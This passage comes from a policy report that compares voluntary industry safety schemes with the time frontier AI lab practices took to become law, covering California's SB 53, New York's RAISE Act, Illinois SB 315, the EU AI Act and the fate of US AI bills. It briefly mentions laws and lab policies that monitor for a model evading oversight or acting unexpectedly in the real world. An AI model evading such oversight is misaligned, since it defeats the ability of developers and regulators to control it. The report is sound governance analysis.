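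OSHA's averages offer limited evidence on whether rulemaking has slowed over time. The agency took 70 months per standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO found no clear trend. Deadlines seem to matter more than the decade. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

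OSHA can skip most of the rulemaking process by issuing an emergency standard. In 1983 it used one to try to tighten the limit on asbestos, estimating that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the estimate too uncertain to prove the "grave danger" that the law required. OSHA had not issued another by 2006, when campaigners asked for an emergency rule on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease in popcorn factories. Officials thought they could prove the danger this time, but manufacturers had already begun to improve ventilation and replace the ingredient, which weakened the argument that a rule was necessary. Voluntary action can therefore make a binding rule harder to justify legally, even if no company intends that.

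Congress allowed one much faster route when it created OSHA, telling the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and letting it skip public comment. OSHA turned about 200 voluntary standards into law this way, but the great majority have not changed since, despite decades of new technology.

### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, utility executives founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a national body to raise safety standards. At a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), INPO's first chairman told regulators that the executives had the idea within two months of the accident. By March 1980 INPO had 36 staff, a budget of $11 million for the year and two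 teams carrying out trial inspections. The NRC already licensed and inspected every plant, so INPO added to the law rather than anticipating it. The chairman said the industry had mistakenly equated safety with obeying regulations.

The oil spill commission described how INPO worked in 2010, when its members were the 26 utilities that ran all 104 US reactors. A team of about 20, including staff borrowed from other utilities, inspected each site every two years. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing for the visit and writing up its findings. INPO graded each site from one to five and revealed the grades to all 26 chief executives in a closed room, where anyone with a four had to explain it on the spot. The utilities' insurer could also see the grades and charged more for badly rated plants. INPO kept its reports from the public but told the NRC about serious problems.

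Starting in December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, reported widespread faults at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, 27 months after the first report. INPO's fierce criticism of the recovery plan then helped force out several top executives. So INPO's power depended partly on a regulator that could close a plant.

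The industry's safety record improved greatly over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, and because every utility joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare with its members.

### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The US trade association adopted it in October 1989. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had expelled no members by the time King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

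King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factory emissions that Congress created in 1986, also in response to Bhopal. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated each plant's expected emissions for the year from its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. They combined the scores of each company's plants and measured how much the combined score improved from year to year.

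Members improved no faster than non-members. In the main models they improved more slowly, but this difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That version estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

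Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, and a report on members alone could easily have presented the decline as a success for Responsible Care. But comparing members with nonmembers also has weaknesses. Companies with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, and if members simply reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

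*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The estimate tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined. The programme may have reduced accidents, with estimates ranging from less than one to about three fewer a year per 100 plants.

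### Why the two schemes differed

| | INPO, as of 2010 | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every utility with a nuclear plant | A minority of chemical companies, including most of the largest |
| Checks | Outside team every two years | Yearly self-assessment |
| Who saw the results | All members' chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The trade association |
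| Cost of doing badly | Dearer insurance and possible closure by the regulator | Pressure from peers and offers of help |

King and Lenox suspected that penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders explained the difference. They also pointed out that there were fewer nuclear utilities, and that these faced less competition because governments regulated their business. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, which allowed a partial test. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members' plants with similar ones outside the programme between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Outside checks may achieve little unless a bad result has consequences for the company.

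Both schemes also arose in industries that the public already distrusted. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in such industries. Their record may therefore not apply to an industry that acts before a disaster. Frontier labs are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they compete much harder.

Even INPO's universal membership may not last. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that, of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some others said they might join, and one said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of power plants, and its chairman justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

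## The delay measured by comparing dates

Frontier AI is too young to have produced an 18-year wait like the one for seat belts, but its dates are easier to establish because the promises and the laws are public documents. The dates have to come from those documents because secondary sources disagree. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, gives January 2027 as the start of California's SB 53, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2026. The earlier date is right because the act sets no general start date, and by default a California law signed in the autumn normally takes effect on the following 1 January. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a copy of the law's main section, gives the same date. In the act, 1 January 2027 is the deadline for state officials' first annual reports, and using it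 as the start date would add a year to the lag.

### The wait for a published safety framework

| Event | Date | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its framework | 19 September 2023 | – |
| California senator introduces SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 5 |
| Same senator introduces SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 16 |
| Governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 24 |
| SB 53 applies | 1 January 2026 | 27 |
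| New York's RAISE Act applies | 1 January 2027 | 39 |
| Illinois's SB 315 requires a framework | 1 January 2028 | 51 |

The lag for publishing a safety framework is 27 months, because SB 53 was the first law to require companies to publish one. The EU's AI Act applied earlier, but it requires companies to assess and reduce risks and keep documents for regulators, not to publish a framework.

California legislators introduced SB 1047 within five months of Anthropic's policy, so most of the 27-month delay came afterwards. This fits the pacing problem better than Collingridge's dilemma, but slow procedure was not the main cause. The legislature passed the bill in less than seven months, and most of its duties would have begun in January 2025 if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in September 2024. His veto therefore accounts for about 12 months of the delay.

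New York postponed its act's effective date after the governor had signed it. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced the signing on 19 December 2025, and the act was due to take effect 90 days later, in March 2026. On 27 March, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the 90 days with a fixed date, 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). This lengthened New York's interval from 30 months to 39. Illinois could change its date in the same way before 2028.

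The later state laws matter less than their intervals suggest, because a large developer that already publishes a framework for California has little new to publish for New York or Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The lag is shorter for companies that adopted frameworks later, because California's rules took effect on the same day for all of them. It was 24 months for OpenAI, which published its framework in December 2023, and about 11 months for Meta, which published its own in February 2025. A short lag can therefore reflect a company's late adoption rather than a quick legislature.

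### Five practices compared

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered most of the other practices in one document, so it is a useful starting point for them too. The table shows the first binding measure that addresses severe risks from frontier models, counting only measures still in force or due to start. It leaves out a revoked US executive order and Chinese rules aimed mainly at other risks. Outside audit and outside testing have separate rows because an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without testing a model.

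| Practice | Anthropic adopts it | First binding measure | Duty applies | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 19 September 2023 | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 27 |
| Reporting incidents | 19 September 2023, to other labs | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | 22 |
| Securing model weights | 19 September 2023 | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | 22 |
| Assessing models used only inside the company | 19 September 2023 | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 27 |
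| Outside audit of compliance | 15 October 2024 | Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | 39 |
| Outside testing of models | By 19 September 2023 | None | – | More than 38 so far |

The laws on reporting incidents go well beyond Anthropic's original promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to share red-teaming results and information about certain threats with other labs, but only once it had models at ASL-3, the level at which it expected a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse. It activated that level's protections in May 2025, and the European reporting duty began less than three months later. The European and American laws also require companies to tell the government, which Anthropic's promise did not. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

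**Securing model weights.** Anthropic promised to protect ASL-3 models well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. California requires a company to describe how it secures unreleased weights and to follow that description. The 22-month delay therefore ends with a general duty to protect the weights, and no law yet specifies which attackers the protection must stop. The delay would be slightly longer if counted from July 2023, when Anthropic and other companies promised the White House that they would protect their weights.

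**Assessing models used only inside the company.** Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would log all internal use of ASL-3 models, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and watch them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In New York's version, officials must agree to the schedule.

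In one respect, the law came before the company's policy on this practice. California's duty to send summaries began about eight weeks before Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its policy in February 2026. The European position is less clear, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover models used only inside the company.

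**Outside audit of compliance.** In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. Illinois will require something similar. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, so companies have almost 18 months to prepare. California considered a longer delay. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a draft that would have required audits from 2030, but legislators later removed that provision.

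**Outside testing of models.** By September 2023 Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether a model could act autonomously. Three years later, no American or European law requires outside testing. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. The AI Act requires testing but lets the company do it itself. CSIS found that legislators in both California and New York had at some point included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills, then removed it.

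### Promises that no law requires

Outside testing is one of several promises that still have no counterpart in law. Another is Anthropic's commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its framework. None of the American or European laws obliges a company to stop training when a test reaches a set level. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power, gained in August 2026, to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials must identify a problem before using that power, whereas Anthropic's pledge was supposed to take effect automatically during training.

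No law requires the 2023 policy's testing schedule either, or its promise to define each safety level in advance. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to hold the companies that distribute its models to similar standards by contract. It promised to fix a dangerous jailbreak promptly, for example in half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it. SB 53 lets companies decide whether to do any of these things.

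Leaving such promises out would make the lag look shorter than it is. A hospital would make the same mistake if it calculated its average stay only from patients who had already gone home, since those who stay longest would be missing. Statisticians call the missing cases "censored" because the observer knows only how long the wait has lasted so far.

The delays for the four practices in the table that are already legal duties were 22, 22, 27 and 27 months, an average of 24.5. The delay for outside audits is 39 months. No law yet covers outside testing, the pause or a specified strength of weight security, and the delay for each is already more than 38 months. Including these four practices raises the average to at least 31 months, and it will rise every month until a law covers the last three.

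This average is only an illustration. Splitting the promises more finely would leave more of them without a law and raise the average. The four completed waits are also not independent measurements, because they depend on just two laws, which took effect on two days. The calculation does establish the direction of the error. Perhaps some promises should never become law, in which case a long wait is not a failure. Anthropic itself dropped the pause pledge after 29 months.

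California's law indirectly makes some promises enforceable, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the act. If that framework contained a promise to pause and the developer broke it, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the developer could also delete the promise, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

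### Governments that moved first or almost together

China regulated generative AI before any lab had a safety framework. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August, five weeks before Anthropic's policy, so the delay measured by date alone was negative.

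But the Chinese rules mostly address different dangers. They require providers to keep illegal content out of their services, use lawfully obtained training data and uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. If it finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must correct the problem and report it to the authorities. These duties resemble testing and incident reporting, but the government designed them chiefly to control information rather than to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

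China's speed is still evidence against the theory that law is always slow. An agency issued the rules, so no legislature had to vote on them. The agency could also reuse the registration system it had built for recommendation algorithms in 2022. Officials had time to respond to comments on the draft, and softened several of its strictest demands, including one that generated content be true and accurate. A government that already has the administrative machinery can evidently regulate a new technology within months if it wants to. The drawback is that outsiders have less power to block or challenge the agency's decisions.

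The United States also acted early, though its reporting requirement did not last. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks after Anthropic's policy. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that trained the largest models, so the duty to report could begin about four months after the policy. Companies had to tell the government who held their model weights, how they protected them, and how the models had performed in red-teaming. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

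The order required companies to disclose their tests and protections, not to meet a standard. Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance, a company needed to report only the red-teaming it had chosen to do. The timing is also not evidence that Anthropic's policy prompted the order, because the White House had announced in July 2023 that it was preparing one, and the six weeks between the two would have been very little time to write such a long document.

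After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, no comparable American duty applied until SB 53 took effect more than 11 months later. A table with one lag per practice hides such a gap because it implies that rules stay in place once made. However, California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which CSIS traces to the revoked order.

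### Early law, late detail: the EU AI Act

The European Commission designed its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act around specific uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. This design was a poor fit for models that could be used for almost anything. The member governments added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, but left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. In June 2023, the Parliament included specific duties for the companies that build such models in its version.

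Negotiators agreed on these duties late and with difficulty. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, less than three months after Anthropic's policy. CSIS notes that member governments had been reluctant from the start to impose duties on frontier developers, and that negotiators used the threshold in Biden's order as a benchmark. They set their own threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

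| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months after the proposal | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 3 |
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 | 38 | 9 |
| Code of Practice published | 10 July 2025 | 51 | 22 |
| Duties apply to new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 22 |
| Commission can fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 34 |
| Duties apply to older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | 75 | 46 |

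The act gives companies four additional duties for their most advanced models: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, and the act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Legislators left that to a Code of Practice, which independent experts would write with help from companies, researchers and campaigners. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The experts finished on 10 July, which left companies 23 days to study the final text before their duties began.

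The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the act, which those that refuse it have to show by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Much of that chapter would already have been familiar to the labs. It asks companies for a "Safety and Security Framework", which resembles a lab's own safety framework, and for a report on each model, which resembles a system card. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found that the Code had a great deal in common with the frameworks companies had already published. Europe had a law on frontier models before most labs had a safety framework, but the instructions for following it came after the labs had worked out many of the practices.

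The Code also adds to what the labs were already doing. It sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted to 15 days for some less urgent harms. It also asks for outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry representatives complained that this went further than the act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

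Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act's duties for general-purpose models. If a duty counts as binding only once an authority can punish a breach, the European lag is 34 months instead of 22. By that measure, California's duties became binding before Europe's, because its attorney general could seek penalties from the day they took effect.

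The rest of the act has moved more slowly. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, legislators expected companies to rely on technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because companies still had no standards to follow. The 2026 amendments moved the start for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the act. The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

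Standards are slow to develop outside Europe too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs. Meserole said the main international standard on managing AI risks had taken four to five years to develop, which he considered far too long.

The Code, by contrast, took a little over nine months from its opening meeting to publication. One likely reason is that its drafters could start from what frontier labs were already doing, whereas no similar company policies existed for high-risk uses. If so, voluntary practice can shorten the time a government needs to make a broad law workable, even when it did not help bring that law about. The comparison is loose, though, because European standards must pass through national bodies and formal votes that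 the Code did not need, and they cover many more kinds of product.

### What the intervals leave out

A law that follows a company's practice does not necessarily result from it, but in this case there is some direct evidence of influence. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a finding by the legislature that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature also found that not all developers were reporting enough and concluded that a compulsory rule was necessary. It therefore knew about the practice and chose to extend it. The act also accepts a system card as a way to publish the required information. However, legislators have a political reason to describe a duty as something companies already do, because it makes the bill look inexpensive to comply with.

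The evidence that New York copied California is much stronger than the evidence that California copied Anthropic's 2023 policy. New York's final act repeats the finding in California's SB 53 almost word for word, along with most of the definitions and the list of ten subjects that a framework must cover. SB 53 and Anthropic's policy cover many of the same subjects but share little wording, and either could have drawn on other sources.

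CSIS prefers the term "coevolution", meaning that governments and companies developed their ideas together. It points out that the same people were involved in several of these efforts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before helping to write the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the expert report that preceded SB 53. The same few labs commented on all these texts, and Anthropic had drawn on government proposals when it wrote its policy. Because ideas passed in both directions, the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

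A law may also require less than the practice it resembles. Anthropic promised in 2023 to publish any change to its policy before it took effect, but SB 53 allows companies 30 days to publish a material change. Anthropic also committed to testing at a fixed interval, while SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework and lets the company decide how often to test. More fundamentally, a company under SB 53 chooses the level of danger at which it must act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement the act, describes this as deliberate. The act relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which should help legislators write better rules later.

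The law requires more in other respects. Anthropic had promised to publish test results after releasing a model, "where possible", whereas California requires a summary by the day of release. California also counts much smaller harms as catastrophes than Anthropic did, starting at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of Anthropic's policy never became law, so the 27 months are best understood as the wait for a legal duty to have and publish a framework.

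The intervals also don't show how many companies a law covers. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and about 15 more that exceeded only the European threshold. The true numbers are probably higher, since companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. But the state laws don't cover a capable model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, so the delay continues for its developer.

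Even when a duty applies on time, the public may see its results much later. Since January 2026, companies have had to send California's emergency services office (Cal OES) reports of serious incidents and summaries of their internal risks. The office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for submitting them. These reports are confidential, but the office must publish its first anonymised account of the incidents by 1 January 2027, a year after the duty began and 39 months after Anthropic's policy. New York officials have until 2028 to publish their first account, and Illinois officials have until 2029.

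## What became of US bills on frontier AI

California's legislature took up frontier AI within five months of Anthropic's first safety policy, and the US Senate had held hearings on it earlier. The delay therefore depends largely on what happened to bills after legislators introduced them. Most bills on any subject die without a vote, so a low success rate for AI bills means little without a comparison to other bills.

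### Counting the bills

*Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that only 4.23% of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached any "terminal outcome". It links the stalling mainly to committees not acting on bills (pigeonholing), the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors, and gaps in expertise.

An earlier version, a conference poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, describes the method. They collected 150 bills from Congress.gov, the official record of federal legislation, up to August 2025 and sorted them by how far each had got. They counted a bill as having a terminal outcome only if legislators had passed it or voted it down. Bills that expired at the end of a Congress did not count, even though they could no longer become law.

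| How far the bill got | Number of bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Waiting on a chamber's calendar | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Voted down | 1 |

These figures do not quite match the headline. They add up to 146 bills rather than 150, and the four terminal outcomes are 2.7% of 150, whereas 4.23% would need six. The collection is also unlikely to contain every AI bill, since *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 181 in Congress in 2023 alone. The bills from 2025 still had more than a year to run when the count ended, so some of those listed as stalled were still pending.

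Khan and colleagues give a rate of 6.25% for bills of all kinds. At that rate, about nine of the 150 AI bills would have reached a terminal outcome, and luck alone could easily move that number up or down by three. Six is therefore within the normal range. Four would be unusual, at roughly one chance in 25, but it is weak evidence that AI bills differ from other bills when so many were still pending.

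The share of bills that became law is a more useful comparison, because legislators rarely vote a bill down. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) found that 4.3% of House bills and 2.5% of Senate bills became law. The rate has since fallen. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 considered nearly 19,000 bills (Washington Examiner, *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*) and passed 274 laws (Legis1), or about 1.4%. It passed fewer laws than any Congress since at least the 1980s (Axios, *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades*, 2024). Three of 150 AI bills became law, or 2%, so AI bills seem to have passed at about the same low rate as other bills.

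None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. But *Is this the least productive Congress ever*, in The Conversation, points out that counts of passed bills treat a law that renames a veterans' clinic the same as a landmark health reform. Such counts also miss bills that pass as part of larger ones. In 2020, for example, Congress set up a national AI research programme by adding it to the annual defence bill.

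Khan and colleagues also tested 12 features of the bills, including their subjects, the chamber they started in and the sponsor's party. Only the number of sponsors predicted stalling, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. They attribute this to broad coalitions prolonging debate, but bills can also gain sponsors while they wait, so the stalling may have come first. Running 12 tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, so the reported 0.027 is statistically significant only if it already includes the correction. None of the 12 features measured expertise, so that part of the explanation needs other evidence.

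State legislatures pass many more AI bills than Congress does. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 new laws among the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, or 21%, using a database last updated that August. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, examined 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states passed AI bills at eight times the federal rate. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while bipartisan support decided which bills became law. This fits poorly with the federal finding that bills with more sponsors stalled more often. State legislatures also pass a larger share of bills on most subjects, so the eightfold difference is weak evidence about AI in particular.

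*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, describes how one bill was pigeonholed. House Bill 934, which contained enforcement provisions for AI, won approval from two committees within a week in the spring of 2025. It then went to the committee on election law and stayed there, though nobody ever voted against it.

Most of the bills in these counts are about topics such as deepfakes and the government's own use of AI. Only a handful are about frontier models, which is too few for statistics, so the history of each one is better evidence.

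### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

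The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS notes that its duties applied not only to developers but also to auditors and companies that rent out computing power. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

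The labs disagreed about California's SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for risks that affect national security. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta warned that developers would stop releasing models for others to download and modify. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, and legislators made several of them. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

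Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a company used a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

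The first of these reasons is less convincing now, because SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties only on large companies. Perhaps he no longer objected to a narrow law once it required less. His wish for more evidence is easier to believe, because he commissioned a report and signed a bill after receiving it.

### The expert report and SB 53

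A group of academics and policy experts published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report emphasised transparency and recommended that outside experts test models' performance and vulnerabilities. Publishing more information would also help researchers learn about the risks, so the report offered a way to legislate before settling how large those risks were.

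Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a much smaller bill, mainly to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and undergo outside audits. The final version left out the audit requirement, which CSIS takes as a sign that there was no clear agreement on whether to mandate audits.

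SB 53 also omits the most contentious parts of SB 1047. It has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement, and no duties for companies that rent out computing power. Its maximum penalty is a fixed sum instead of a share of training costs. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the conservative think tank AEI, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But someone has to read the disclosures and tighten the rules when a company's own standards prove too weak.

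### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten act uses most of California's text, omits the ban, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

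An early version also required outside evaluation. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and that the signed text omits it. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee the developers.

Illinois kept compulsory audits in SB 315, which otherwise resembles the two earlier laws. CSIS had expected that a similar requirement in a Michigan bill might fail, as California's had. The Illinois requirement passed both chambers and the governor's review.

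### Did the modest bills win?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The six state bills it compares stood as follows in mid-2026.

| Bill | Duties beyond a published framework and reports | Outside audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ban on unsafe releases, shutdown ability, checks on computing customers | Compulsory | Vetoed |
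| California SB 53 | Few | Added, then removed | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on unsafe releases, later removed | Required in an early version, then removed | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Few | Compulsory | Law |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Few | Compulsory | Pending |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Few | Disclosure only | Pending |

The California pair is the best evidence for this conclusion, because the same senator wrote both bills and the same governor decided on them, a year apart. New York's act also grew milder before it became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement.

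Strict bills passed the legislatures of two states, SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act, with its ban, in New York. California's governor then vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act. Modest bills can also stall, as the one in Massachusetts did.

A bill's similarity to company practice does not fully explain its fate either. SB 1047 was closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than SB 53 is, because SB 1047 and the policy both restricted what a company could do with a model it judged too dangerous. Unlike the policy, however, SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Audits are another imperfect fit, since Illinois required something one leading lab already accepted (Anthropic had promised outside reviews of its compliance in 2024), but California and New York rejected the same idea.

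States have made companies disclose and follow their own rules, but have so far avoided telling them which risks are unacceptable. This generalization rests on only three laws, and the second copied much of the first. Companies also objected most to the strictest bills, so the record doesn't show how much a bill's fate depended on its content and how much on their opposition.

### Congress from the forums to the moratorium

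Congress was discussing stronger measures than California's before the first lab framework existed. In early September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models. On 13 September, six days before Anthropic published its framework, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Schumer's initiative and the licensing plan as more ambitious and restrictive than the dozens of narrower bills on matters such as AI in political advertising and the surveillance of workers.

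Neither became law. Schumer's group published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that encouraged committees to write their own bills and called for much more spending on AI research. The committees wrote some, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing one on frontier safety.

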